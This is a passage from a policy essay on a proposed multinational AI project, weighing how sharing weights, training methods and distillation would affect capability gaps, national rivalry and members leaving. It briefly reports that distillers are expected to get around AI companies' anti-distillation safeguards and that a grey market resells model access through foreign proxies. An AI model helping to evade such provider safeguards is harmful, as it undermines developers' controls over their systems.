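IFP's estimate is also uncertain because evidence about distillation is scarce. Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan, an American technology policy researcher, told the newspaper that the gap could almost double without distillation. But he and IFP may be relying on some of the same data, which would make their agreement weaker support for the estimate.

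### Reassurance or danger

A government that fears falling behind might race less if it knew it could match the leaders within a few months. It would also see inside the project, so it would not have to guess what its rivals had built. This is the best argument for letting capability spread, but it applies mainly to countries that are behind.

The leader may react in the opposite way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows, and that they should keep that lead as large as possible. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people how large a lead would make slowing down comfortable, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the answer depends less on benchmarks than on how threatening China seems. If so, a joint project that helped other countries catch up would probably make the United States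 more anxious, even if every member behaved well. US consent matters most because the United States has the most to share.

Anthropic makes the most direct case for danger, arguing that democracies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, but independent tests give some support to its concern. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. AISI sees the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, and sharing the methods more widely would shorten that gap.

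A country could also join, learn and leave. ITER's licences remain valid after a member withdraws, and its partners can accept this because the knowledge is useless without factories and many years of work. A member that left an AI project with a copy of the weights could use the model immediately. Dividing the weights among the founders would prevent this, but the country's researchers would still know how the project had trained the model. In the example, that knowledge would let a former member with ample computing power match the model in three months instead of seven. The advantage would probably shrink as the project adopted methods the country had not seen.

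Members with many chips and experienced companies could do the most with this knowledge, so their departure would be the most worrying. A small country with few chips would gain little from leaving.

Sharing also affects whether the project could slow down safely. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into those it develops at home and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. The derived part should stop growing if American companies stop advancing. A joint project that taught its members to train frontier models themselves would replace derived capabilities with domestic ones, so a pause by the project would slow those members less.

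### Whether different rules would change the result

A ban on national programmes would stop members from building rivals while they obeyed it, but its effect depends heavily on where the computing limit is set. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. The model scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which took perhaps ten times as much computing. MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have prohibited both models, while Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed both and so would leave room for strong national programmes for now.

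Distillation lets a company reach the same ability with less computation, which makes a strict limit harder to maintain. A ban would also leave members without practice, so if the project collapsed, they would be in much the same position as India's ITER suppliers.

Tiered access would limit how many countries could leave with the most valuable knowledge, but it would also concentrate the gains among the top members, probably those with the most chips. Partial members would receive a service. The project could give them more by allowing authorised distillation, in which a member uses the answers from the project's model to train a smaller one for its own hospitals or schools. CNAS notes that OpenAI already offers distillation tools to business customers. Members would get some practice in training models, although the project would have to decide which skills they could copy.

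Hosted use, in which members get only API access, gives the project the most control but does not stop leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects them to get around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Anthropic's models through foreign proxies. It also points out that a model working as a programmer has to show its code and most of its actions, which rivals can learn from even when the reasoning is hidden.

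If such safeguards worked, membership could become much more valuable. In the example, a member with little computing power matches the project in 6.5 months, while a similar outsider that cannot distil needs 13. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that tighter controls on chips and distillation could already leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A project that kept its models from outsiders would have a similar effect, giving them more reason to join. But a member's advantage would then be mainly access, which the project could withdraw.
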